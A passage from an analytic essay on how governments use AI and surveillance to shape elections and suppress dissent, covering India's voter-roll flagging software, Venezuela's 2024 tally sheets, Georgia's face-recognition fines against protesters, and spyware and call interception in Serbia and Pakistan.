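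Most of these deletions came from booth-level officers rather than matching software. The officers went house to house and marked voters as absent, moved, dead or duplicated, and those voters had no way to appeal. The commission had dropped duplicate-detection software in Bihar, telling the Supreme Court that many suspected duplicates weren't duplicates.

Software came in during the second phase. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative group, established how it worked from internal records and interviews with officials. The commission digitised paper rolls from more than twenty years earlier. Voters then linked themselves to their own or a relative's entry on the old roll, and the program compared the records. It flagged a "logical discrepancy" if more than six people named the same ancestor, if a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter, if a grandparent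 was less than 40 years older, or if names or genders didn't match.

A spreadsheet could apply these rules, so any AI in the system was probably used to read the scanned rolls and convert names between scripts. Many of the errors arose in those steps. In West Bengal the program converted Bengali names into English before comparing them. It rendered the surname Xalxo, common in one tribal community, as "Khalkho", and as a result flagged people who had spelled their own name correctly. It also flagged people who had shortened "Mohammed" to "Md". A senior official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitisation was 95% or 60% accurate. The commission has said that details of the software are trade secrets.

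By mid-December 2025 the program had flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, about 17% of its voters, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, about 40%. The commission told the Supreme Court that it did not generate notices automatically and that officers signed them after "application of mind". Two of those officers told The Reporters’ Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 a day. Four people sharing 4,000 notices over eight hours would have about 29 seconds for each.

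How many flagged people lost their vote depended heavily on what happened next. In West Bengal the discrepancy category covered about 13.6 million people, according to SCC Online's *West Bengal SIR*. Judicial officers later examined 6.01 million disputed names and struck off 2.72 million, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *91 Lakh Names Deleted From Bengal Electoral Rolls After Judicial Scrutiny*. That is 45% of the names they examined, roughly 20% of those in the discrepancy category, and 30% of the state's 9.08 million deletions. (Supreme Court Observer gives a lower total of 8.39 million.)

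In Delhi, 3.3 million people received notices, including an election commissioner and India's foreign minister. Software had flagged 1.93 million of them for discrepancies, and the rest couldn't show a strong enough link to the old roll. After protests, the commission told officers to collect documents from voters at home instead of summoning them to hearings. By late October 2026, officials had cleared 98% of the discrepancy cases, according to *Delhi SIR*, a Hindustan Times report. Delhi and West Bengal differ in other ways, since West Bengal borders Bangladesh and had an election deadline, but their flagging rules were similar. Much of the gap between them probably reflects how hard it was for voters to answer a notice.

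The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally, says the revision removes illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. The Trinamool Congress, which governed West Bengal until the 2026 election, says the revision removed genuine voters. It identified only about 1,600 foreigners in six states, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Consider notices on voter deletions when alerted’*. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reports that 63% of the people deleted in West Bengal were Hindus and 34% were Muslims, who make up a smaller share of the state's population.

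At least in Murshidabad, a mostly Muslim border district, that imbalance seems to have come from which names went to judicial officers rather than from how strictly the officers ruled. The district has about 8% of the state's people but 18% of the names sent to the officers, who struck off 41% of them, slightly less than the state average. This doesn't prove that anyone designed the software to find Muslims. The Wire, an Indian news site, found that deletions in the urban and industrial belt came far more from the draft roll than from this process, though it doubts that the pattern was random.

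The Supreme Court's main ruling came in May 2026, six months after Bihar had voted and too late to affect that first election. The court upheld the Bihar revision, finding that the revision served free and fair elections and was within the commission's powers, as LiveLaw reported in *'SIR Meets Proportionality Test'* (2026). In West Bengal, the court let people vote if a tribunal had allowed their appeal before a cut-off date, but not if their appeal was still pending. In October it said that it had allowed the discrepancy category there only as an interim arrangement and had never decided whether it was lawful. The judges asked whether finding discrepancies on such a scale involved any human judgement, according to Hindustan Times in *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6*.

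By late November, deleted voters in West Bengal had filed 2.22 million appeals, and officials had filed another 1.61 million against people still on the roll. The 19 tribunals had decided just over 100,000 of them, Hindustan Times reported in *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority*. At that pace the rest would take more than twenty years, though the court has ordered the commission to add tribunals. The petitioners' lawyer said that 93% of decided appeals had gone in the voters' favour. That rate may be lower for the rest if the early cases were unusually strong.

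It is unclear whether the deletions changed who won. In April the judges remarked that they wouldn't interfere with a result unless the winning margin was smaller than the number of excluded voters (Roy, 2026, *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*). In August a lawyer for a Trinamool member gave them a list of 31 constituencies, arguing that BJP margins in some seats were well below the number of deletions, and the judges asked whether they could order fresh elections (Jain, 2026, *'Can We Direct Fresh Elections?'*). Even where the margin was smaller than the number of deletions, the deletions may not have changed the result. If a candidate won by 5,000 votes and officials had deleted 20,000 names, half of them eligible people who would have voted, those 10,000 people would have had to split at least 75 to 25 against the winner to change the result.

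India's case shows that an election authority with untested software can put millions of people's right to vote in doubt within weeks, faster than officials, courts or voters can correct the mistakes. It doesn't show a ruling party using AI to remove its opponents. But a ruler who wanted to manipulate a voter roll would find this method very useful, because the manipulation would look like routine maintenance.

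### Districts, campaigns and polling stations

District boundaries can turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats. In five districts of 100 voters each, a party can win three seats with 51 votes in each, or 153 votes in all, which is 31% of the total. Rules for allocating seats can do this more openly. In Mexico, a "governability clause" let the ruling party keep its legislative majority with little more than a third of the vote.

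Electoral mapmakers have used software for decades, and AI helps them mainly by predicting more precisely how each street will vote. Their opponents can use similar programs to draw thousands of maps under neutral rules and show that the official map is an extreme outlier. In a weak democracy, the government still has the advantage because its opponents need a court willing to throw the map out. During the campaign, AI's main uses are propaganda and surveillance.

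Many African governments now check voters' fingerprints or faces at polling stations to stop people voting twice or in the name of the dead. A device compares a new scan with the one from registration and accepts the voter if the two are similar enough. Requiring a closer match stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine voters, such as farm workers with worn fingertips. If 7 million people turn out and the devices wrongly reject 1% of them, whether those 70,000 people can vote depends on officials. When a device failed to read President Goodluck Jonathan's fingerprints in Nigeria's 2015 election, which he lost, officials let him vote after a manual check.

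Miriam Golden, Eric Kramon and George Ofosu studied such machines during Ghana's 2012 election by sending observers to randomly selected polling stations. Machines were about half as likely to break down where an observer was present, which suggests that many of the breakdowns elsewhere were deliberate. The researchers also found more ballot stuffing and other fraud where machines broke down.

Better face matching would reduce honest errors, but people could still exploit machine failures. If officials fall back on the paper roll when a machine fails, someone who wants to stuff ballots can break the machine. If they turn voters away instead, someone can break machines in opposition areas. Biometric checks also can't protect the vote counts that officials write down after the polls close.

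### Cheating when already ahead

Alberto Simpser found in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013) that many governments manipulate elections they would have won comfortably, or cheat far more than winning requires, and that some make little effort to hide it.

According to Simpser, rulers inflate victories they would have won anyway because of the effect on everyone else. If a ruler with 55% real support announces 80%, opposition voters may decide that voting is pointless, donors may stop giving, and officials may decide they need to keep him happy, all of which makes his next election easier. People don't have to believe the figure, because getting away with an obvious lie also shows how firmly he controls the state.

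In models where citizens coordinate around an election result, a false margin of 60 points can keep them at home even if the ruler really did win. A popular government therefore also has a reason to manipulate elections, and checking whether the right candidate won isn't enough. This makes cheap methods of manipulation more dangerous than their effect on close races suggests.

### Checking the count

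The main defence against a false total is parallel vote tabulation, in which observers watch the count at a random sample of polling stations and send in the figures to produce an independent estimate of the result. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is about 1.96 × s ÷ √n, where n is the number of stations sampled and s is how much a candidate's share typically varies between stations (the standard deviation). The size of the country hardly affects it. With 1,000 stations and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin is 1.96 × 20 ÷ 31.6, or about 1.2 points either way. Sampling 4,000 stations would halve it.

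If the government announces 52% for the president and the sample gives 46%, someone has very probably changed the figures after the count. If the true result is within a point of a tie, the sample is too imprecise to show who won. The sample is also biased if the missing reports aren't random. Suppose the president averages 48% at nine-tenths of stations and 90% at the rest, where his supporters keep observers out. His real share is about 52%, but the observers' sample gives 48%, an error more than three times the stated margin.

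A sample count also can't detect anything that happened before the count. If officials stuffed a ballot box in the morning, the observers report the stuffed total. In Kenya in 2017 and Malawi in 2019, independent sample counts matched official results that the courts later annulled.

AI makes it easier to check the results from every polling station instead of a sample. A program can read photographs of thousands of handwritten tally sheets, add up the votes and flag any sheet that doesn't match the official figures. It can also look for tampering. For *The Fingerprints of Fraud* (2019), Francisco Cantú trained a neural network to recognise altered figures and ran it on more than 50,000 tally sheets from Mexico's 1988 presidential election. He reports signs of alteration in about a third of them.

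Photographing tally sheets can reduce election fraud even without AI. In Afghanistan in 2010, Michael Callen and James Long told officials at randomly chosen polling centres that they would photograph the tally sheets, so the officials knew somebody else would have a copy. Their *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015) reports that this cut the theft of election materials by about 60% and reduced votes for candidates connected to election officials by about 25%.

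Statistical tests of published results are even cheaper because nobody has to visit a polling station. Analysts look for signs of fraud such as too many round percentages, or stations where turnout and support for the ruler are both nearly total. But these tests can raise false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean districts will flag about 10 out of 200. Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook concluded in 2011 that a popular test based on Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit should appear, was about as reliable as a coin toss.

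False alarms about election fraud can do damage. During Bolivia's 2019 election, observers from the Organization of American States publicly questioned a late shift in the count towards President Evo Morales, which helped fuel the protests before he resigned under pressure from the army. Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez later showed that the shift had ordinary explanations, such as which areas reported late. Their finding doesn't prove that the election was clean, because the observers had also reported other irregularities. AI will make it easy for anyone to run dozens of statistical tests for fraud on election night and publish the result that looks worst.

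### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela in 2024, the opposition proved that the government had announced a false result, and the government stayed in power anyway. The government had started manipulating the election much earlier. The authorities barred the leading opposition politician, María Corina Machado, from standing. They cited irregularities in her declared assets and her support for American sanctions, and the supreme court upheld the ban (Folha de Pernambuco, *Delcy Rodríguez promete eleições limpas na Venezuela, mas não anuncia data*). Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat, ran instead. Millions of Venezuelans had emigrated, but the authorities let only about 69,000 register to vote abroad.

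On 28 July people voted on electronic machines. When the polls closed, each machine printed a tally sheet with its totals and an identifying code, and the parties' witnesses were entitled to copies. The opposition had spent months training its witnesses to insist on theirs. Soldiers and officials turned some witnesses away, but volunteers carried the copies that others obtained to scanning points. Within days the opposition had put images and totals online, where anyone could look up a polling station's results.

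The electoral council had announced shortly after midnight that President Nicolás Maduro had won by 51% to 44%. The opposition's sheets, from about 83.5% of the machines, gave González 67% and Maduro 30%. If the missing sheets represented 16.5% of the votes, winning all of those votes would still have left Maduro behind by about 56% to 42%. An independent sample count by academics also gave González about two-thirds of the vote, and the Carter Center, which had observers in the country, concluded that González had won.

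The council's own figures also looked odd. It gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. Those are the whole numbers closest to 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the total. Honest counts would match one-decimal percentages this closely in about one in 100 million elections. An official could have received only the rounded percentages and calculated the vote counts from them, so the pattern doesn't prove theft by itself, and the tally sheets are much stronger evidence.

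The government called the sheets forgeries but never published its own to prove it, blaming a cyberattack. Generative AI will make that accusation more plausible in future elections, since a convincing picture of a tally sheet will cost almost nothing to make. An opposition will need evidence that is harder to fake, such as paper originals, codes that outsiders can verify, and witnesses from rival parties with matching copies. Publishing quickly also helps, because a forger would need time to make tens of thousands of sheets consistent with one another and with what people saw at their own polling stations.

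Proof didn't bring a transfer of power because nobody who could enforce the result was willing to. The supreme court validated Maduro's victory. People protested, as theories of self-enforcing democracy would predict after such a public signal. But the army stayed loyal, and the security forces arrested about 2,000 people. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. Maduro also risked arrest if he left office, since the United States had indicted him in 2020 and was offering a reward for his capture. That made even a modest chance of holding on worth taking.

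American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, but González did not take office. The supreme court ordered that Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, be sworn in, and she has governed since with Donald Trump's support. Asked in May when there would be an election, she replied, "I don't know, someday" (Gamba, 2026, *Venezuela’s acting president deflects questions about elections*).

Talks between her government and part of the opposition began in August, without Machado's party. The first agreements included renewing the supreme court. Global Voices' *Camino a la transición en Venezuela* (2026) describes local civil society groups as supportive but worried that the change will be cosmetic. They have some reason to worry. Infobae's *La mayoría de jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan* (2026) reports that at least 16 of the 20 sitting judges have applied to keep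 their jobs, including the court's president, who sat in the chamber that validated Maduro's victory. The National Assembly, which Maduro's movement controls, is due to make the final choice on 11 December.

*Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (RTVE, 2026) describes an American plan under which Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant once the court and the electoral council have new members, and call an election within six months. The State Department expects the vacancy in 2027. The roadmap under negotiation puts regional elections first, and Machado rejects that order, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). Machado returned to Venezuela on 25 October. Four days later, Rodríguez promised elections "with the world as witness" but did not set a date.

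## Surveillance of opponents and protesters

Venezuela's opposition could prove that the announced result was false because thousands of people were willing to watch the count and take copies of the tally sheets. Surveillance can make people less willing to take such risks, and governments can also use it to identify those who do. Georgia has one of the best-documented surveillance systems outside the closed autocracies.

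### From a street camera to a frozen bank account

Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, claimed 54% of the vote in the parliamentary election of October 2024. An exit poll had given it 41%, and international observers reported serious irregularities, according to Amnesty International's *Anatomy of Repression* (2026). On 28 November the government suspended its bid to join the European Union until 2028. Large crowds protested outside parliament on Rustaveli Avenue in Tbilisi, and some people were still returning every evening in June 2026.

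*Seen and Silenced*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated systems, describes a lecturer it calls Nino, who went to a protest around New Year. About ten weeks later, a judge's assistant phoned to summon her to a hearing, where she saw footage of herself trying to cross the road. The court fined her 5,000 lari (about €1,620) for blocking the road but never sent her the ticket. Five months later, she found that her bank accounts were frozen.

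In December 2024 a department of Georgia's interior ministry ordered 30 cameras from the Chinese company Dahua. Operators can turn and zoom them remotely and read what someone is typing on a phone from about 40 metres away, according to OC Media's *Georgian Dream is watching*. The 30 cameras cost about 85,000 lari (€27,000), according to findings by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) that the Bulgarian newspaper Sega reported. That is equal to 17 fines like Nino's. The department bought another 100 cameras in February 2025. The ministry and the city of Tbilisi together spent about $1.2 million on cameras and licences from December 2024, according to Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026).

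A camera that detects a face can distinguish it from the background and perhaps note a beard or glasses, but identifying the person requires a separate program. Since 2013, the ministry has bought a program called Polyface from Papillon, a Moscow company. Polyface compares street images with photographs in the civil registry, and the ministry has also asked to be able to search images from social media. AlgorithmWatch found that the program can scan a live crowd automatically, stopping at each clear face for a few seconds, or alert an operator when someone on a watch list appears.

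From early 2025 the ministry was also identifying people the police didn't already know, whom a watch list would miss. A 26-year-old told OC Media that he wasn't a public figure, did no activism besides protesting and posted little about politics. He was fined for what he thinks was the only evening he protested without a mask.

The ministry's 2018 contract let up to 30 officials search for faces at once, and a 2024 contract removed that limit. But the latest version of Polyface arrived only in June 2025, months after the fines began, so the ministry probably didn't need the extra capacity to start fining people.

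In December 2024 Georgia's parliament raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari, more than twice the average monthly income of 2,212 lari (Human Rights Watch, *Georgia*, 2025). Since February 2025 the police have been able to issue these fines themselves, and a court reviews the case only if the person appeals. Several protesters told Amnesty International that they missed the deadline because they never received a notice. The authorities then froze people's bank accounts and public transport cards.

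Fines can also accumulate, because each evening counts as a separate offence. Gota Chanturia, a teacher, received 73 fines between February and September 2025. Human Rights Watch puts the total at 365,000 lari, equal to 73 fines of 5,000, while Amnesty International puts it at 315,000. The higher figure is nearly 14 years of average income.

The ministry publishes little, so it is hard to say how many people it has fined. The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association counted 2 million lari in fines by 18 March 2025, or about 400 fines at the new rate. According to The News International's *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines*, an opposition party claimed more than $6.5 million in fines for January alone, which would be about 3,500 fines. For all of 2025, Georgia's human rights ombudsman reported 8,200 alleged offences under the article on assemblies.

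Georgia's government insisted at first that it used face recognition only at airports and borders, according to Civil.ge's *RFE/RL’s Investigation Explores Concerns Over Georgia’s Expanding Surveillance System*. A defence lawyer told AlgorithmWatch that a prosecutor had let slip in court, "We use Artificial Intelligence", before a colleague told her to be quiet. On 1 July 2026 Mamuka Mdinaradze, the minister who coordinates law enforcement, said the government would try to install face recognition cameras throughout the country and "not only on Rustaveli Avenue", according to Georgia Today's *Georgia Plans Nationwide Facial Recognition Network and New Anti-Drone Defenses* (2026). He said the purpose was security and crime prevention. The ministry already has 9,822 cameras in its network, and 2,589 of them read number plates.

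The footage is harder to get when the police are the suspects. OC Media reports that when investigators looking into alleged police violence asked several agencies for recordings, the agencies often replied that the cameras were broken or under repair.

### What made the protests smaller

AlgorithmWatch overstates the effect of the cameras when it concludes that they broke the protest movement after force had failed. Its own article describes hundreds and perhaps thousands of people on the avenue every evening, 580 days into the protests. The protests did become much smaller, but the authorities took many other actions during the same period, so the cameras may not be the only cause.

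| Date | What the authorities did |
|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | Beat protesters and detained at least 486 people |
| December 2024 | Raised fines tenfold, banned masks at protests, let police detain people preventively for 48 hours, bought 30 cameras |
| January–March 2025 | Began issuing fines from footage, raised the maximum detention from 15 to 60 days, froze funds that paid protesters' fines |
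| July 2025 | Made detention automatic for a new offence by anyone with unpaid fines |
| October 2025 | Made repeat offences, such as wearing a mask or blocking a road, punishable by up to two years in prison |
| December 2025 | Extended the penalties to people standing on pavements |
| March 2026 | Made it a crime to campaign systematically to present state bodies as illegitimate |

The beatings probably didn't shrink the crowds, at least at first. Amnesty International reports that more people came out after seeing the violence on television, and that parliament changed the laws because violence had failed. Fines sent by post don't produce footage of that kind. A Georgian lawyer told OC Media that the new repression was "a silent one", meant to replace physical crackdowns so that the wider public would be less outraged.

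The effects of the cameras and the new laws are much harder to separate, because each makes the other more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police can identify one protester in 100 without face recognition and one in ten with it. Under the old fine of 500 lari, an evening's protest without face recognition had an expected cost of 5 lari. Either raising the fine to 5,000 lari or adding face recognition increases the expected cost to 50 lari. Doing both increases it to 500 lari, almost a quarter of the average monthly income. It would make little sense to attribute a particular share of that hundredfold rise to AI.

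For a while, donors paid protesters' fines through common funds, and one woman told AlgorithmWatch that a fine felt "almost like a badge". Prosecutors froze the funds' accounts in March 2025, and Nino says far fewer people came out after that. She had raised the money for her own fine in half an hour, but she stopped going to Rustaveli Avenue because she didn't want others to have to keep supporting her. A student stopped after she heard about the footage and after the government had also banned masks, and a civil servant with three children stopped when the penalty became jail.

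The protesters also found ways around the cameras, and the government changed the law in response. When police began detaining people for standing on Rustaveli Avenue, some protesters moved to smaller streets that were harder to control. Parliament then extended the penalties to pavements, and courts jailed people whom the cameras had recorded standing on a largely empty pavement.

Fatigue must also explain some of the decline. Few people can protest every night for a year and a half, and these protesters had won neither a new election nor a return to EU talks. The authorities had also jailed many potential protest leaders. More than 100 protesters were in prison by mid-2026, and courts had sentenced eight politicians to seven or eight months for refusing to testify to a parliamentary commission. *Report on Developments in Georgia in Respect of Human Rights* (Grzebyk, 2026), written for the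 Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes a combination of violence, almost complete impunity, heavy fines, detention and an attempt to ban the main opposition parties.

A better test would compare attendance in towns with and without the new cameras, since protests had spread to 37 of Georgia's 55 cities. Interviews with people who stopped protesting are weaker evidence, because they can't show how many would have stopped anyway. Still, the ministry could hardly have fined so many unknown people weeks later, without stopping them in the street, if it couldn't identify their faces. Face recognition very likely made the protests smaller, mainly by making the new laws enforceable.

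### The calibration dilemma

Governments also want to predict who will organise the next protest. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that such prediction has a flaw that more data and better engineering can't remove. A prediction system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. Lowering this threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, while raising it does the reverse. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

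The trade-off between missing organisers and wrongly flagging other people is severe because organisers are rare. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 1,000 organise protests. A surveillance system on a loose setting catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On a strict setting, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
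| Organisers flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 400 |
| Other people flagged (false positives) | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flagged people who are organisers | 8% | 38% |

If police arrest everyone the loose setting lists, they arrest 11 innocent people for each organiser. Most of those innocent people have families and friends who know they did nothing. The strict setting still lists mostly innocent people, and it leaves 400 organisers free to carry on. The loose setting would list as many organisers as innocent people only if it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 innocent people.

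Rulers may swing between the two settings. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash" and give China's zero-Covid policy as an example. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and the national government abruptly eased the rules on 7 December. This shows a government punishing too many people and then retreating, but it is weak evidence about AI prediction because the lockdowns were a public health policy and economic strain also pushed the government to end them.

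Officials and citizens make the errors worse. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials who must meet stability targets have reasons to manipulate the figures, and that citizens respond to surveillance by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. A system trained on data about past organisers may therefore be poor at identifying current ones.

A ruler can soften the dilemma, though, for example by having officers investigate the people on the list before arresting anyone. Suppose they investigate all 10,890 people whom the loose setting flags, correctly confirming 90% of the organisers and wrongly confirming 5% of the others. They end up with 810 organisers and about 500 innocent people. That is far better for the ruler than either setting alone, but it needs officers who can carry out nearly 11,000 investigations.

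False positives also hurt a ruler less when the punishment is mild or hidden. People who lose a promotion or wait longer for a passport may never learn that a computer flagged them, and so may not protest. The dilemma therefore restrains a government that makes mass arrests much more than one that quietly discriminates. False positives are also riskier for a ruler who needs votes, because the relatives of 9,990 wrongly arrested people could decide a close election.

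### Naming a face is easier than predicting dissent

The Georgian system mainly identifies people who have already come to a protest, so it mostly doesn't need to guess what anyone believes or plans. The government has made standing on the road an offence, so the ministry only needs to match a name to the picture. Hungary's 2025 law allowing face recognition against people at banned marches works in much the same way.

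Facial identification also produces errors. Suppose a registry has 3 million photographs and the program wrongly matches two different faces once in every 10 million comparisons. Each search then produces 0.3 false matches on average. But an operator can compare the two pictures, check the person's age and address, and drop the case if the image is unclear. The ministry can also ignore everyone it can't identify with confidence. Even if it can name only one protester in ten, nobody in the crowd will know whose face was clear enough to identify.

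Careless police can still do great harm. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* describes the case of Angela Lipps, who spent more than five months in jail because of a mistaken face match. In Georgia, however, better software wouldn't help most of the people who contest their fines, because they admit that they are the person in the picture. They say that they blocked nothing because the road was already closed when they stepped onto it.

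Identification also makes prediction easier. Among a million adults, one in 1,000 is an organiser, but in a crowd of 5,000 protesters, perhaps 500 are. If the ministry applies the loose setting only to the crowd, it flags 450 organisers and 45 others. Organisers then make up 91% of its list, compared with 8% when it screens all million adults. The ministry can also see who comes every night, who brings the megaphone and who stands with whom. A Georgian cybersecurity expert told AlgorithmWatch that the software can reconstruct a person's full history of protest. The calibration dilemma is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI can pick future dissidents out of a whole population, but it gives protesters little protection.

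### China and its customers

China is an easier place to test whether face recognition prevents later protests, because many local governments there bought it at different times. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, tests this by combining more than 9,000 incidents of unrest from news reports with about three million government contracts.

Local governments bought more face recognition in the months after unrest in their area. A later drop in protests wouldn't show that the purchases worked, because unrest usually dies down on its own. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at protests in good weather, which makes people more likely to protest and doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Good weather led to fewer protests in places that had bought more face recognition than in places that had bought less.

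The evidence from China is better than Georgia's because it separates the effect of the purchases from the ordinary end of a protest wave. It is still limited, since the incidents come from news reports and leave out unrest that reporters never heard about. Local governments also bought cameras along with the software, and places that invest heavily in policing may differ in other ways. China has no competitive national elections, and its citizens had few legal ways to organise before the cameras were installed.

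The companies that won these contracts also benefited. They produced about 49% more software products in the two years afterwards, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Access to government data seems to be part of the reason, since a firm that works for the police can train its programs on huge numbers of faces. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) likewise describes how surveillance and innovation reinforce each other, but it also considers how censorship and surveillance can hold research back.

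*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy face recognition from China. This pattern did not hold for AI from the United States or for other advanced technology from China. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese face recognition in years when they had domestic unrest, like Georgia's in December 2024. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions.

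That last finding doesn't show that imported cameras weaken democracy. A government that has decided to weaken the courts and the press may buy cameras as part of the same plan, and might have succeeded without them. Georgia had owned Polyface for more than a decade before it used the program against crowds of protesters. In 2024 the government became willing to use it that way, and the number of cameras and the size of the fine also changed.

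### Stopping protests before they start

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu, 2021) models "preventive repression", such as surveillance, arrests and travel bans that keep an opposition from mobilising. In the model, an opposition group decides how much effort to put into mobilising, and a government decides how much to put into preventing it. New technology can help both, because phones and social media make it easier to gather a crowd and also to find the people organising it.

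Dragu and Lupu find that technological progress leads to more preventive repression and makes it more likely to succeed, so these effects don't cancel out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mass protest would do a ruler 100 units of harm, the opposition has a 0.3 chance of bringing one about, and a round of arrests would cut that chance by a third, to 0.2. The arrests are worth 10 units to him, so he won't make them if the money they take and the anger they cause would do him 15 units of harm.

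Suppose messaging apps now raise the opposition's chance of success to 0.6. The same arrests would cut it by a third, to 0.4, which is worth 20 to the ruler, so he makes them. A technology that helped only the opposition has led to more repression. If surveillance also improves, so that the arrests cut the chance by three-quarters, to 0.15, they are worth 45. The opposition then has half its original chance of success, despite its better tools. In Dragu and Lupu's model, the opposition also tries less hard when it expects to fail, which strengthens the effect.

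Visible violence is a bad measure of repression. A government that stops people from gathering has no protests to break up by force, so it may look gentler as its control improves. If police violence falls after a country installs surveillance, that could mean the government has become more restrained, or that it no longer needs the violence.

The model is about authoritarian rulers and includes no elections or free press. In a weak democracy, these could make preventive arrests more damaging to the ruler. If newspapers report the arrests and voters punish the ruler for them, and this raises the damage from 15 to 50, the arrests aren't worthwhile even with the better surveillance. This is the sanctioning theory again, and it fails in the same way if few people hear about the arrests.

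Surveillance may also change what a government does for everyone else. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance, and found that local governments arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. He argues that rulers who can't tell who is angry have to keep the whole population reasonably content, and that surveillance lets them identify their most determined opponents and deal with them directly instead. If that also applies where people vote, even citizens who never protest could lose some of the benefits a government provides because it fears discontent.

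### Phones and calls

Authorities can use cameras to identify people at a protest and search phones to find out who planned it. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) documents how Serbia's police and intelligence service got into the phones of activists and journalists. The report draws on interviews with 13 people the agencies had targeted and 28 civil society representatives.

Surveillance in Serbia often began with an ordinary police encounter. In February 2024, police took the journalist Slaviša Milanov to a station after a traffic stop, and he left his phone at the reception desk. Amnesty International's technical analysis found that someone had unlocked it with equipment from the Israeli company Cellebrite and installed NoviSpy, a Serbian spyware program that can copy what is on the screen and switch on the microphone or camera. The Serbian authorities also used Pegasus,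 a much more expensive spyware program that can infect a phone remotely. Polish authorities had used Pegasus against the head of an opposition election campaign.

Neither program needs AI to work. These tools also face the calibration dilemma to a lesser degree, because an organiser's phone contains the names of the other organisers. If police access the phone of an activist in a 200-member planning group, they get 200 names without predicting anything. AI could help them sort through the messages afterwards.

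Sega, citing BIRN, reports that Serbia's government had also installed more than 8,000 cameras with face recognition by the end of 2024, although parliament had not passed a law allowing biometric surveillance. The interior ministry hasn't confirmed using face recognition on protesters. According to RFE/RL, fines sent by post cited video footage as the means of identification, and some recipients said that no officer had identified them at the protest.

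In June 2025, during mass protests led by students, plainclothes police stopped a car carrying two students, Ivana Milenković and Lazar Stojanović. When Milenković offered her identity card, the officers told her it wasn't necessary. Stojanović says the police forced him to give them the code to his phone. Prosecutors accused both of preparing to overthrow the government, citing a bugged meeting that the two students say they didn't attend. Pro-government media published the police video of their arrest within hours, before any court had considered the evidence.

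Pakistan's system covers far more people. In *Shadows of Control* (2025), Amnesty International reports that the intelligence services can intercept calls and messages from at least four million mobile phones at a time, and that a separate firewall can block websites and internet connections across the country. Telecom companies must connect their networks to the interception system. Much of this came out because Bushra Bibi, the wife of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, went to court after recordings of her private calls appeared online.

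Collecting calls on that scale is much easier than listening to them. If four million phones each carry ten minutes of calls a day, there are about 670,000 hours of recordings to hear daily. That would take about 83,000 people working eight-hour shifts, nearly as many as the 91,000 East Germany's Stasi employed in 1989. Speech recognition can turn the recordings into text, and a language model can then search the text for plans, names and complaints. With AI, a government would therefore need far fewer loyal staff to make use of the calls it already collects. This is the clearest way current AI could remove one of the practical limits on rulers that Levitsky and Way describe.

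People may change their behaviour even if they don't know exactly what the system can do. One Pakistani journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story about corruption, the authorities questioned people he had called. He now goes for months without speaking to his family because he fears making them targets. Sources who expect to be questioned after every call will stop answering, so journalists will expose fewer abuses.

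### Before anyone votes

An election depends on people who take risks months before polling day by organising meetings, standing as candidates, giving money and agreeing to watch the count. Surveillance can reduce the number willing to do each of these, even if every adult is still free to vote.

Organisers matter most because others wait for them to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much a crowd can depend on a few people. If one of 100 citizens will protest alone, a second will join once one person is there, a third once two are, and so on, all 100 will protest. If the police frighten away only the second citizen, the first protests alone and nobody else comes. A government that deters a few of the most willing people can therefore prevent a large protest without frightening most of its citizens.

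Surveillance can also isolate organisers from their supporters, and an opposition party can lose members this way without the police arresting anyone. The student in Tbilisi avoided standing near people she thought the state was targeting. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), by Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues, reports similar accounts from people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who described changing how they communicated and whom they met.

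Surveillance can directly disrupt a campaign. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ugandan security officials, helped by technicians from the Chinese company Huawei, had broken into a WhatsApp group used by the opposition politician Bobi Wine, who was preparing to run for president. The officials learned of his planned rallies, stopped them and arrested him along with dozens of supporters. Huawei denied taking part.

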